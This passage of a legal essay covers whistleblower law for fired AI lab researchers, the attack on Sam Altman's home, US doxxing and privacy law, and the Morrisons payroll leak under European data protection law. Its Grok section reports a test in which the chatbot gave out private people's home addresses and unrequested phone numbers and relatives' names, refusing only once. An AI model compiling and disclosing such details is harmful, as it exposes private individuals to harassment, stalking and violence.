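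Finally, a protected report must have contributed to the dismissal. Suppose Korbak warned his manager in writing about a specific danger in August, and also sent METR a file that OpenAI had told him not to share. If the warning was protected and contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him over the file anyway. That would be fairly easy if it had fired others for similar breaches. None of this would help Korbak if he had warned only METR.

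California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, has almost the same limits on who can receive a protected report. But it protects a report of a violation even when making such reports is part of the employee's job. Korbak could rely on that rule if he had told a manager about a violation during the investigation.

### Evaluators as recipients

Four days after the dismissals, Nolan quoted Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups and thought there probably should not be one. Bullock added that this did not make the firings right, and said he would wait for more facts.

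Employees who report to an evaluator such as METR reach people who test models for a living, and few people in an attorney general's office have that expertise. But evaluators cannot order a company to change anything. Any group can also call itself an AI safety organisation, so a statute that protected disclosures to every such group would give employees wide freedom to distribute trade secrets.

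Korbak could argue that METR was different because OpenAI had invited it to investigate and had put him in touch with it, so in a sense he was talking to people who worked on OpenAI's behalf. SB 53 still does not cover disclosures to METR's investigators, because they were not OpenAI employees and had no authority over him.

British law handles this situation better. When a worker reports to an outsider under a procedure that the employer has authorised, the law treats the report as one made to the employer. A London researcher whose company had told him to brief METR would probably be protected if he reported a danger to METR in the agreed way, but he would not be protected if he sent the same information to a friend at another organisation over Signal. The EU's Whistleblower Directive also lets companies appoint an outside body to run their internal reporting channel, so a developer in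 Paris could choose an evaluator.

California could adopt the British rule without giving employees a general right to talk to outsiders, because the company would still choose its evaluators and write the procedure. But a company could avoid the rule by inviting no evaluators or writing a very narrow procedure. Korbak and colleagues already fear that OpenAI will use their dismissals to limit its auditors' access. The White House accord gives companies a moral reason not to do that, but apparently no legal one.

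### How courts infer a motive

Managers rarely admit that they fired someone for making a report, so courts usually have to infer the reason from circumstances. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a whistleblower suing under Sarbanes-Oxley must prove only that his report contributed to his dismissal, not that his employer bore him any ill will.

California's highest court had reached a similar result under state law in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, a paint salesman for PPG, reported that his supervisor had told him to mix unpopular paints to the wrong shade so that the company would not have to buy them back from a shop. PPG said it had fired him for poor sales. The court held that he did not have to prove this reason false, because an employer can have both lawful and unlawful reasons for firing someone. These rulings would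 help an OpenAI employee who had broken an information rule if she had also made a protected report.

A dismissal soon after a report is often the first sign of retaliation. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), however, the Supreme Court found that a gap of 20 months suggested no connection. The court also said that an employer who was already planning to act does not have to stop because the employee complains. Since 2024, California law has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of certain complaints, but the employer can rebut that presumption.

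The dates are consistent with both sides' accounts. OpenAI dismissed Korbak about five weeks after METR's report made the company's failures more widely known. But it began its inquiry after the article about Astra, which gave it an ordinary reason to look for a leak. The open letter cannot have caused the dismissals, because the researchers published it a week after them.

Courts also look at how the employer treated other people who did the same thing. Most of the 394 employees who signed the petition are a poor comparison, because signing a petition discloses no company information. A better comparison would be a product engineer who had discussed model designs with an outsider in disappearing chats and received only a warning. For Wang, it would be other employees who opened a message by mistake and reported it.

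The same issue arose in 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over the planning document he had shown to outside researchers. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that sharing safety ideas this way was normal at OpenAI at the time. If he could prove that, and show that nobody else had lost a job over it, OpenAI's stated reason for firing him would look weak.

Aschenbrenner might still have struggled to prove why OpenAI fired him. Mowshowitz, who warned that he was telling only Aschenbrenner's side, also mentioned that Aschenbrenner had refused to sign a 2023 staff letter demanding that the board resign. Firing him for failing to support the chief executive might have been unfair, but it would not have been retaliation for reporting a danger. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI named his security memo as the reason for firing him. If he could prove that, a court would have little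 need to infer the motive. But the law then offered little protection for a security memo that did not allege a violation.

An employer also looks less credible if its explanation for a dismissal changes. If a manager first blames a budget cut and later blames poor work, people may suspect that neither was the real reason. But the explanations have to conflict. In *Nidds v. Schindler Elevator* (1996), a federal appeals court held that an employer had not shifted its reasons when it gave different but compatible ones.

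OpenAI's public statements about the three researchers have been vague but consistent. On October 1 it said that they had violated its procedures for sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026), and it said much the same eight days later. It gave each of them a different reason in private, as one would expect if they had done different things. Balesni has the strongest grounds for disputing the company's account. OpenAI told the public that the dismissals were not about speaking out, but he says it told him that he had spoken too much to safety organisations. The company could answer that it meant he had disclosed too much information. Notes from the meeting where he was told this might show what it meant.

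In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan for an "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company's stated reason, which was unrelated to the handling of information, was that she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to the radio station KFGO. A court would want to know who had complained about her, and whether they did so before or after she objected to the product. If the company opened its investigation only after her objection, and on an old complaint it had previously ignored, a jury might well conclude that it had been looking for an excuse to fire her.

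Even that might not have helped her, because erotica is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53. OpenAI could probably have fired her for opposing the product, and openly given that as the reason, unless she had reasonably believed that the product would break a law and had said so.

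## The attack on Sam Altman's home and American law on publishing personal details

In April 2026, police arrested a man at OpenAI's headquarters who was carrying a document listing names and addresses that supposedly belonged to AI executives and investors. This was personal information, whereas OpenAI's dispute with its three researchers concerned company information. The man seems never to have worked for an AI company, so whistleblower law doesn't apply to his case. The relevant laws are those on privacy and doxxing, which also apply to employees who publish their colleagues' details.

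### The attack and the charges

Prosecutors say that at about 3:30 a.m. on April 10, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home. It set fire to the top of the driveway gate and hurt nobody. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

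Police found him with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and the document, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). Its first part, "Your Last Warning", allegedly called for killing AI companies' chief executives and investors, listed names and addresses for several of them, and asked readers to join him. Prosecutors have not said whether the addresses were correct or where he found them.

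Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that includes petrol bombs under federal law. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) also lists state charges of arson of the gate and attempted arson of an occupied building.

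None of the announced charges is for writing or carrying the list. Unlike a published list of addresses, a private one exposes nobody until its owner acts on it or shares it, and many people keep such lists for harmless reasons, such as delivering legal papers. Here the list matters mainly as evidence of Moreno-Gama's intent, and the District Attorney describes it as a "list of targets".

On the day of the attack, he also emailed a version of the document to representatives of his former college. Prosecutors have not said whether that version included the addresses. If it did, he came closer to doxxing, because California's criminal statute covers email as well as public posts. But a prosecutor would have to show that the email was likely to lead to harassment or violence, and college officials were much more likely to call the police than to harass or attack anyone.

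Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May. Newsday (2026) reported that his lawyer, Diamond Ward, blamed "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm". She accused prosecutors of turning "a vandalism case" into an attempted murder case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. A judge ordered Moreno-Gama to stay away from Altman, OpenAI and other AI executives if he is ever released.

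Later that month Judge Kenneth Wine ordered him held until trial. Wine accepted that the defendant might be seriously ill but thought the attack and the long preparation for it showed he was dangerous, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that in June police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned the defendant's hotel to request a late checkout, and who they thought might be a co-conspirator.

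A court set a preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At a preliminary hearing, a judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial. No trial appears to have taken place by early December.

### How often people publish AI staff's details

Documented cases of people posting the private details of AI company staff are rare. Most reported attacks and threats have targeted prominent people, and it is seldom clear how the attacker found them. On April 6, for example, someone fired 13 bullets through the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026) describes this attack and the one on Altman's home, but does not connect either one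 to an address posted online.

The small number of reports may understate the problem. Someone whose address appears online has good reason to get it removed quietly, because publicity would lead more people to look for it. Journalists also tend to avoid drawing attention to such posts. Still, the attack on Altman is not evidence that activists routinely publish engineers' addresses.

The nearest well-known precedent involved owners of cars made by Tesla, Elon Musk's company. In March 2025, 404 Media reported on Dogequest, a website that claimed to show their names, addresses and phone numbers on a map. The site used a picture of a Molotov cocktail as the cursor and offered to remove owners who proved they had sold their cars. Nobody appears to have built an equivalent for AI staff.

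### Grok and home addresses

In December 2025, Dupré described a test of xAI's chatbot, Grok, in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*. The news site Futurism gave Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures, often entering just a name followed by the word "address".

Grok returned a correct, current home address for ten of the 33 people. For seven more it gave a correct but outdated home address, and for four it gave an accurate work address. In a dozen cases it returned details of someone other than the person Futurism was looking for. It often added unrequested phone numbers, email addresses and names of relatives, and it refused outright only once. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined similar requests, citing privacy.

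Futurism's sample is too small to give a reliable rate for the whole population, and Futurism did not test AI company staff specifically. Wrong answers are also dangerous, because an attacker who trusts one might go to a stranger's house.

Most of this information was already online. Data brokers, which collect and sell personal records, publish it on sites that Dupré says generally do not violate federal privacy law. Grok searched the records quickly and matched them with social media profiles and workplace websites. In January 2026, Sherman's *Dear Chatbots* cited the results and appealed to chatbot companies to stop helping people dox others with brokers' data. The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) classed the disclosures as an AI incident, its category for harm that has already happened.

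xAI's terms of service forbid users to violate people's privacy, but the company did not answer Futurism's questions and does not appear to have announced a fix since.

Doxxing statutes do not apply easily to a chatbot that gives out addresses. They usually require intent to cause fear or harassment, which would be hard to prove against xAI. A user who asks for an address in a private chat has not published anything. A user who asks Grok in a public thread on X, where anyone can see the reply, might count as having made the address available, but courts do not seem to have decided this.

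California residents can reduce what chatbots find about them. Since August 2026, data brokers have had to act on deletion requests that residents submit through a single state website. The requests do not cover government property records, so a homeowner's address may remain easy to find.

### Suing over private facts

Most American states allow people to sue someone who publicises private facts about them, even if the facts are true. California's highest court set out the requirements in *Shulman v. Group W Productions* (1998). The person suing must prove four things:

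1. The defendant disclosed the fact publicly.
2. The fact was private.
3. A reasonable person would find the disclosure offensive and objectionable.
4. The fact was not of legitimate public concern.

Lawyers often call the last point the newsworthiness defence, but in California the person suing must prove that the fact was not newsworthy. Someone who wins can recover damages for emotional distress as well as financial loss.

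Ruth Shulman was badly injured when her car left a motorway. A television crew filmed the rescue, and a nurse on the rescue helicopter wore a microphone that picked up Shulman's words, including that she wanted to die. The programme aired without her consent. The court held that the broadcast was newsworthy because her condition and words were logically connected to a story about emergency medicine, and the programme did not intrude on her privacy out of proportion to their relevance. But it let her sue over the recording itself, which could be an unlawful intrusion even if it was never broadcast.

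An executive's approval of a dangerous model would easily pass this test of newsworthiness. Her medical history normally would not, unless it explained the decision. Her home address seldom helps anyone understand the story, but it may not count as a private fact, because neighbours know it and property records may show it. Courts have generally refused to hold people liable for repeating facts from public records, which is one reason lawmakers wrote separate doxxing statutes.

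### The doxxing statutes

The United States has no general federal law against doxxing. It is a federal crime to publish restricted personal information about certain officials, jurors, witnesses and their families with intent to threaten them or help someone else harm them. This law does not protect people merely because they work at an AI company. Federal stalking law can apply to someone who repeatedly uses the internet to harass or intimidate a person, but a single post is usually not enough.

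States have filled some of the gap. California's main criminal provision is section 653.2 of the Penal Code. Since 2025, section 1708.89 of its Civil Code has let victims sue over much the same conduct. Illinois has had a Civil Liability for Doxing Act since 2024.

| | California Penal Code, section 653.2 | California Civil Code, section 1708.89 | Illinois Civil Liability for Doxing Act |
|---|---|---|---|
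| Who brings the case | A prosecutor | The victim | The victim |
| Intent | To put the victim in reasonable fear for their own or their immediate family's safety, and to cause imminent unwanted physical contact, injury or harassment by someone else | The same | That someone will use the information to harm or harass the victim, with knowledge or reckless disregard of a likely death, bodily injury or stalking |
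| Actual harm | Not necessary | Necessary | Significant economic injury or emotional distress, fear of death or serious injury, or a substantial disruption of the victim's life |
| Consequences | Up to a year in county jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both | Compensation, $1,500 to $30,000 in statutory damages, punitive damages, legal fees and court orders | Damages, legal fees and court orders |

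All three apply only when the victim has not consented. Both California provisions also require that the post be likely to incite or produce the contact, injury or harassment, but a prosecutor could bring a case even if nobody acted on the post.

California's requirements are hard to meet. Suppose an activist posts an engineer's address with the words "visit him tonight and make him afraid to go to work". A prosecutor could use the wording as evidence of both purpose and timing. If the activist posts only the name and address, the prosecutor must infer the purpose from other evidence, such as earlier posts or private messages. An activist who wanted only a quiet vigil outside the house would probably not have committed the crime, even if a reader threw a brick.

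The Illinois law does not require the harassment to be imminent, so it applies more easily to slower campaigns. But the person publishing the information must know, or recklessly disregard, that the victim would probably suffer death, injury or stalking, so intending to annoy someone is not enough. The law also exempts people who give personal information to the police when reporting a crime, and activity that the federal or state constitution protects.

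### First Amendment limits

The intent requirements exist partly because the Constitution protects a great deal of true speech, including some that badly hurts people. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a sheriff's department had left a police report in its press room that named a woman who had reported a rape. A trainee reporter copied her name, and the newspaper printed it. A man then phoned the woman's mother and threatened to rape the daughter again. The daughter moved house and sought police protection. A jury awarded her $100,000 under a Florida law that barred the mass media from publishing such names.

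The Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that a state may punish a newspaper for publishing truthful, lawfully obtained information about a matter of public significance only when the punishment is needed to protect an interest of the highest order. Florida did not meet that standard, partly because it had released the name itself and its law applied to newspapers but not to a neighbour who spread the same information. The justices declined to rule that publishing true information is always protected. *Bartnicki*, the case about the intercepted phone call, later applied the principle from this case to a radio host.

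A home address can have this protection when it is part of a political protest. In 2016 a California blogger posted the home addresses and phone numbers of 40 state legislators who had voted for gun controls, after the state decided to build a database of people who bought ammunition. The legislature's lawyers demanded the removal of these details under a statute that protects officials' addresses, and the company hosting the blog complied. In *Publius v. Boyer-Vine* (2017), a federal judge blocked the state from applying the statute to the blogger, because he had taken the details from public sources and used them to protest about privacy.

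That ruling would only modestly help someone who posted AI engineers' addresses. The legislators were elected officials and the blogger was responding to their votes on a database, whereas an engineer's address gives no information about how a company tests its models. The statute in *Publius* also applied to anyone who ignored a written demand, but sections 653.2 and 1708.89 require an intent to frighten, so a court should find them easier to uphold.

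A list of names can also be a threat because of its context. In the 1990s, anti-abortion activists circulated "wanted"-style posters that named doctors and gave some of their addresses. Three doctors had been murdered after earlier posters of this kind appeared. A related website listed doctors and crossed out the names of those who had died. The posters contained no explicit threat, but in *Planned Parenthood v. American Coalition of Life Activists* (2002), a federal appeals court held, by six votes to five, that the First Amendment did not protect them. The court reasoned that doctors on the lists had good reason to believe they would be attacked next.

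A person who published a list of AI executives in the style of "Your Last Warning" after April 2026 would invite the same comparison. But the case against them would be weaker, because the earlier violence was one firebombing that injured nobody rather than three murders, and five judges dissented even in the case involving the murders. Since *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the government must also prove that the speaker at least recklessly disregarded the risk that others would take the words as a threat.

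### Confidentiality and the right to discuss pay

An employee, unlike an activist, has a confidentiality agreement that normally still binds her after she leaves. It can cover a staff directory or an internal chat, and the company can sue her for breach even if publication does not violate a colleague's privacy. The First Amendment gives her little protection, since courts can enforce her promise much as *Cohen v. Cowles Media* let a source sue newspapers for breaking their promise to keep his name confidential.

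Federal labour law limits such promises. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector workers, whether or not they have a union, when they act together over pay and conditions. Three engineers who compare salaries and then ask for a rise are protected, and their employer may not use a confidentiality agreement to forbid the conversation. A worker who suffers retaliation can complain to the National Labor Relations Board, normally within six months, and may win back her job and lost pay.

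The act does not cover independent contractors or supervisors. A supervisor is someone with authority to hire, dismiss, discipline or responsibly direct other workers, using independent judgement. A senior researcher who chooses her own experiments is probably covered, but one who also runs a team may not be. California's Labor Code closes part of this gap by forbidding employers to stop any employee from disclosing their own wages or working conditions.

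The federal right protects staff trying to improve their own working lives. It could cover complaints that safety testers have to work 80 hours a week before each launch. A warning that a model could help terrorists is mainly about the public, so a worker would struggle to bring it under the act unless she could connect it to working conditions.

Legal protection also depends on where the information comes from. In 2015 Erica Baker, then an engineer at Google, started a spreadsheet where colleagues could enter their own salaries. She later said that some of them used it to get fairer pay. The act protects workers who share their own pay in this way. But in a 1982 case, the labour board upheld IBM's dismissal of an employee who had distributed the company's confidential pay data, because staff remained free to discuss their own pay.

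### Four posts by a former employee

Suppose an engineer has just left an AI company in California. He believes it released a model that had failed a safety test, and he publishes four posts under his own name.

Suppose a whistleblower publishes a post naming the executive who approved a release and saying that she saw the failed test before signing. Her role in a risky launch is a matter of public concern and not a private fact, so she would almost certainly lose a privacy claim. The doxxing statutes do not apply if he wants people to know who was responsible and is not trying to get anyone to frighten her. If strangers then abuse her online, the harm to her is real but does not prove that he intended it. His more serious risks are a defamation suit, if he is wrong about what she saw, and a claim for breach of his confidentiality agreement. SB 53 would not protect the post, because the post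 is public.

Next he posts an internal chat log in which managers discuss the failed test. It includes the names of four junior testers, one of whom mentions an upcoming surgery. The log is better evidence than his own account, but posting it is a clearer breach of confidentiality because it is the company's own record. The testers' names are probably not private facts, but the surgery is, and it has no logical connection to the model's safety, so that tester could have a good claim under *Shulman*. Blacking out the testers' names and the remark about the surgery would remove most of the privacy problem without weakening the story, though the company could still sue him for publishing the rest.

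If the log also showed the testers complaining together about their hours, the labour act would protect their conversation, but it would not automatically protect him for copying and publishing the log.

**The salary spreadsheet.** He then publishes a table of what 600 named colleagues earn, to show that the company pays its safety staff less than its product staff. Whether the law protects him depends mostly on how he got the table. If colleagues entered their own pay to campaign for better terms, and agreed to publication, he has a strong argument under the labour act. If he downloaded the table from the human resources system, the IBM decision counts heavily against him, and colleagues who had not agreed to take part might sue over their privacy. He may publish his own salary in either case. Average pay by department would make his point without naming anyone, although the company could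 still object that he took the underlying data.

Last, he posts the home addresses of 40 colleagues from the staff directory, with the comment "they should have to answer for this in person". He has probably breached his confidentiality agreement. He also loses much of the protection of *Florida Star*, because he took the list from his employer and not from public records. It is less certain whether he has committed a crime. A prosecutor would argue that the comment invited people to confront the engineers at home, and that the danger was obvious after the attack on Altman. He would reply that he wanted people to question the engineers, not attack them. But section 653.2 covers unwanted harassment as well as violence, so that reply would not clear him if the evidence showed that he wanted crowds outside their doors to frighten them.

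If a jury in a civil case agreed with the prosecutor's reading, each colleague who suffered harm could seek between $1,500 and $30,000 under section 1708.89 without proving an exact financial loss. If all 40 won, the statutory damages alone would total between $60,000 and $1.2 million. His true reports about the failed test would not be a defence, because readers could understand them without knowing anyone's address.

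If he had copied the same addresses from property records and posted them without comment, the case against him would be much weaker, though the engineers would be just as exposed. Because the law focuses on intent, it protects reporters and protesters, but it leaves some people without a remedy when a stranger who publishes their details claims to have meant no harm.

### How companies have responded to threats

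Companies have mostly responded by increasing security. In November 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had told staff at its San Francisco offices to stay inside after an apparent threat from someone formerly connected with the protest group Stop AI. OpenAI also advised them to take off their badges when leaving and avoid clothes with the company's logo. Stop AI said it was committed to non-violence. Rory Moran of the security firm United Security told Dawn in April 2026 that technology companies' demand for physical protection had clearly risen in recent months.

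California also lets an employer seek a restraining order on a worker's behalf against someone who has harassed or credibly threatened the worker. Such an order targets one person's conduct and requires evidence, and it is less controversial than monitoring political opponents in general.

In September 2026, the magazine The American Prospect published Dan Boguslaw's investigation, *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists*. Boguslaw (2026) says that job advertisements and interviews with senior security officials at Anthropic show the company building an extensive system to track opponents of rapid AI development. According to him, Anthropic watches for activists near its executives and protests near its buildings, and is also trying to predict incidents, which in some cases means reporting people to the police before they have committed a crime. Krištopaitytė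 (2026) covered the story the next day in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*.

Anthropic did not respond to the Prospect's request for comment and does not appear to have answered the report publicly since. Job advertisements are good evidence of a company's plans but weaker evidence of whom it has watched, what it records about them or how often it calls the police. Boguslaw describes the approach as "pre-crime", which could mean anything from passing on an explicit threat to reporting someone for frequently attending protests.

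The attack on Altman is a fair reason for some monitoring. Valerie Sizemore, a co-founder of Stop AI, said that before the attack Moreno-Gama had asked in the group's Discord chat whether he could discuss violence against AI company founders. Moderators told him that such posts would get him banned, and he never returned. A security team that had seen the exchange might have had reason to look into him. But it would also have been reading the messages of many people who opposed violence, including the moderators who warned him.

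American law allows a private company to read public posts and send guards to watch a demonstration. The company may also tell the police about someone it honestly considers dangerous, but in California it can be liable if it knows the report is false or makes it with reckless disregard for the truth. If its security staff kept a file of activists' home addresses, possessing the file would not be doxxing, just as possessing "Your Last Warning" was not, but publishing it could be if the company meant to cause fear and harassment.

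Labour law is stricter about a company's own workers. An employer generally may not spy on staff who are organising over pay or conditions, or give them the impression that it is. A security team that photographed a protest against AI would probably break no labour law if all the protesters were outsiders. But if it used the photographs to identify company engineers protesting about their working hours, those engineers could complain to the labour board.

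## The Morrisons payroll leak and European data protection law

American doxxing laws depend heavily on the publisher's intent. European data protection law requires anyone who publishes another person's details online to have a lawful reason, even if they meant no harm.

The leading British case on publishing colleagues' details involves the supermarket chain Morrisons. It is especially useful because the courts dealt with both the employee who posted the data and the employer that had trusted him with it. No similar case about an AI company appears to have reached a European court, but the same rules apply to every industry.

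### Skelton's grudge

Andrew Skelton was a senior IT auditor at Morrisons. In May 2013 an envelope he had left in the company's post room came open, and staff found white powder inside. Police suspected it was amphetamine and arrested him, and Morrisons suspended him for several weeks. The powder was a legal slimming drug that he sold as a sideline. Morrisons let him return but gave him a formal warning, which he bitterly resented.

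That November his manager asked him to pass the company's payroll data to its outside auditor, KPMG, as he had done the year before. He did so but kept a copy. On January 12, 2014, he posted a file about 99,998 employees on a file-sharing website. According to the High Court's *Various Claimants v WM Morrisons Supermarket Plc* (2017), the file contained their names, home addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers, national insurance numbers, bank details and salaries. He put a colleague's initials and date of birth in the account name to frame him.

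The file attracted little attention. On March 13, the day Morrisons published its annual results, Skelton sent the data to three newspapers, posing as a worried member of the public who had found it online. None of them printed it. The Bradford Telegraph and Argus alerted Morrisons, which got the file taken down within hours.

Police first arrested an innocent employee who had extracted the data for the audit. They arrested Skelton two days later, and in July 2015 a judge sentenced him to eight years in prison. In Panopticon's *Morrisons triumphs in the Supreme Court*, Morrisons' barrister, Anya Proops, puts the cost to the company at more than £2.26 million and says much of it was spent on protecting staff from identity theft.

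Someone who posts a few colleagues' names is unlikely to receive a sentence like Skelton's. His convictions included fraud and an offence under the Computer Misuse Act, and the data protection offence carried only a fine.

### Why Morrisons did not have to pay

9,263 current and former employees sued Morrisons, according to 5RB (2020), the chambers of the barristers who represented them. They argued that the company had itself broken data protection law and that, even if it had not, it was responsible for what Skelton had done.

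The trial judge, Brian Langstaff, rejected the first argument. Data protection law places most duties on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. When Skelton decided to use his copy to hurt Morrisons, he became the controller of that copy. Morrisons remained the controller of the original and had to keep it secure, but only about 22 people had access to the whole database. Langstaff faulted Morrisons only for having no organised system to make sure staff deleted such files from their laptops after an audit, but this made no difference because Skelton had taken his copy before any check was due.

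The employees also argued that Morrisons was vicariously liable. Under vicarious liability, an employer may have to pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of their job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Langstaff and the Court of Appeal both accepted this argument.

In April 2020 the UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed them in *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc (Appellant) v Various Claimants (Respondents)*. It held that an employer is liable only if the wrongful act was so closely connected with the employee's authorised work that it can fairly be regarded as done in the ordinary course of his employment. Morrisons had authorised Skelton to send the data to KPMG, and this task gave him the opportunity to post it online. Morrisons was not liable, because he posted it in pursuit of "a personal vendetta" rather than the company's business. Proops contrasts him with a managing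 director who assaulted a subordinate at an impromptu drinks party. The director's company was liable because he was asserting his authority over the subordinate in work matters at the time.

Employers can still be vicariously liable for employees' data breaches, because the court rejected Morrisons' argument that data protection law ruled out such liability altogether. 5RB considers that part of the ruling far more significant for other companies. If a recruiter at an AI company in London sends a job candidate a spreadsheet of her team's salaries and phone numbers to persuade him to join, the company could well be liable, because she is still doing her job, though badly. If she posts the same spreadsheet online because the company passed her over for promotion, the company is in much the same position as Morrisons.

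An employer can also be directly liable if poor security makes a leak possible. Langstaff held that the security a company needs depends partly on how much harm a leak could do and how much the precautions would cost. On that reasoning, an AI company whose staff have received threats should guard home addresses more carefully than a supermarket would.

European Union courts may be stricter with employers. In a 2024 case against the German legal publisher juris, the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a controller cannot avoid paying compensation merely by showing that someone under its authority ignored instructions. It is unclear how far the ruling applies to an employee with a vendetta, and British courts do not have to follow it.

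### When someone who posts staff details becomes a controller

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, applies directly in every member state, and Britain has kept its own very similar version. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It includes an engineer's name and job title, even if she has put both on LinkedIn.

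Skelton became a controller by using his employer's data for his own purposes, but a person can become one without having worked for the company. An activist who builds a spreadsheet of AI researchers from public websites decides what to collect and why, so he is the controller of the data in it.

The GDPR exempts people who use data for "a purely personal or household activity". Someone who texts his sister about a colleague's illness would normally be exempt, but two cases under the GDPR's predecessor show why the exemption rarely covers open publication:

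- **Lindqvist.** Bodil Lindqvist helped to prepare people for confirmation at a Swedish church. In 1998 she made web pages that described 18 of her parish colleagues in a mildly humorous way, in several cases with their phone numbers. She also mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working part-time. Swedish authorities fined her about €450. In the European Court of Justice's *Bodil Lindqvist* (2003), the judges held that the pages were not a purely personal activity, and that the remark about the foot was health data.
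- **Buivids.** Sergejs Buivids filmed police officers while he gave a statement in a Latvian police station, and posted the video on YouTube. The European Court of Justice's *Buivids* (2019) rejected the household exemption because he had not restricted who could watch, so an indefinite number of people had access. It did not matter that the officers were at work.

The GDPR covers an engineer who lives in Paris and posts her colleagues' details, but often not someone in California who posts the same details. It applies to a controller based outside the EU only if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor those people's behaviour. A single post would probably not meet either condition, but a regularly updated file on where Paris researchers live and travel could count as monitoring.

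### Legitimate interests and journalism

A controller needs one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Consent is one, but the colleagues in a leaked document have seldom given it. A whistleblower would more often rely on "legitimate interests", which involves three questions:

1. Does the publisher, or someone else, have a legitimate interest in the disclosure? Informing the public about a dangerous product would normally qualify.
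2. Is publishing this particular detail necessary for that purpose?
3. Do the person's own interests and rights outweigh it?

Most posts of home addresses would fail on the second question, because readers do not need an engineer's address to understand what her company did. Health data is even harder to justify, because the publisher needs both a legitimate interest and a special ground, such as the person's explicit consent or her having clearly made the information public herself.

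Journalists could hardly work if all these rules applied to them in full, so Article 85 of the GDPR requires each country to make exemptions for journalism where they are needed to reconcile data protection with free expression. The exemptions differ between countries. In Britain, a publisher can rely on the exemption only if it reasonably believes that publication is in the public interest and that following the rule in question would be incompatible with journalism.

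The exemption can also cover people who are not professional journalists. In *Buivids*, the European Court of Justice defined journalism broadly, as disclosing "information, opinions or ideas" to the public by any medium. Buivids said he wanted to expose police misconduct, and he did not have to prove that any had occurred to rely on the exemption. But the judges held that not everything people post online is journalism, and left the Latvian courts to decide whether his video was.

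Even a genuine journalist must balance the story against the privacy of the people in it. Courts consider how much a publication adds to public debate, how well known the person is, how the publisher got the information, whether it is true and the consequences of publishing it. They also consider whether the publisher could have reduced the intrusion. The newspapers that received Skelton's data could have reported that Morrisons had lost control of its payroll data without printing any bank account numbers.

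People whose details appear online can complain free of charge to a data protection authority, which can order the publisher to erase the details. For someone whose address is circulating, erasure may matter more than compensation. They can also sue for compensation, including for distress. The European Court of Justice held in 2023 that they must prove they suffered harm, but that the harm does not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. The authority can also fine the publisher up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Fines must be proportionate, so an individual can expect to pay a tiny fraction of the maximum.

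### The British offence

Employees who copy staff records can also commit a crime under British law. Section 170 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain or disclose personal data without the controller's consent. Keeping the data without consent is also an offence, so an engineer who leaves a company with the staff directory on his laptop could break the law even if he never shows it to anyone. The CPS's *Data Protection Act 2018*, guidance from the public prosecutors of England and Wales, explains that section 170 builds on an offence in the 1998 Act, which was one of those Skelton committed. The penalty is still only a fine.

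The consent that matters here is the company's, not that of the colleagues in the directory. Without defences, the section would let a company that had hidden a scandal call in the police whenever a whistleblower's evidence contained a name. The accused person therefore has several defences, and must prove the one they rely on. They include showing that:

- the disclosure was necessary to prevent or detect crime
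- it was justified in the public interest in the particular circumstances
- the person acted with a view to publishing journalistic, academic, artistic or literary material, and reasonably believed that the disclosure was justified in the public interest

The last defence is easier to meet than the general public-interest one, because someone preparing a story can rely on a reasonable belief that publishing is in the public interest, even if that belief is wrong. An employee who gives evidence to a reporter could try to use this defence, even if the reporter is the one who publishes. It would not have helped Skelton, who wanted revenge and was not preparing a story.

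### The four posts in London and Paris

The former engineer in California believed his company had released a model that had failed a safety test, and he published four posts about it. If he had lived in London or Paris, he would have become a data controller when he published the first post.

That post named the executive who approved the release. The writer would probably win in Europe too, because her decision is the subject of the story. But under the GDPR he must be able to show that he had a good reason to name her, whereas in California she would have to prove that the information was not newsworthy. The GDPR also requires him to take reasonable steps to be accurate. In London, if he learned of her approval from company records, he might need a public-interest defence under section 170, and his would be strong.

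The results differ more for the chat log, which named four junior testers and mentioned that one was about to have surgery. In California, disclosing the surgery could support a privacy claim, but disclosing the names probably could not. In Europe, all four testers could have a claim, because readers can follow the conversation without the testers' names. The mention of surgery is health data, much like the mention of an injured foot in *Lindqvist*. The EU's Whistleblower Directive could excuse a breach of data protection rules, but only for details that were necessary to reveal wrongdoing.

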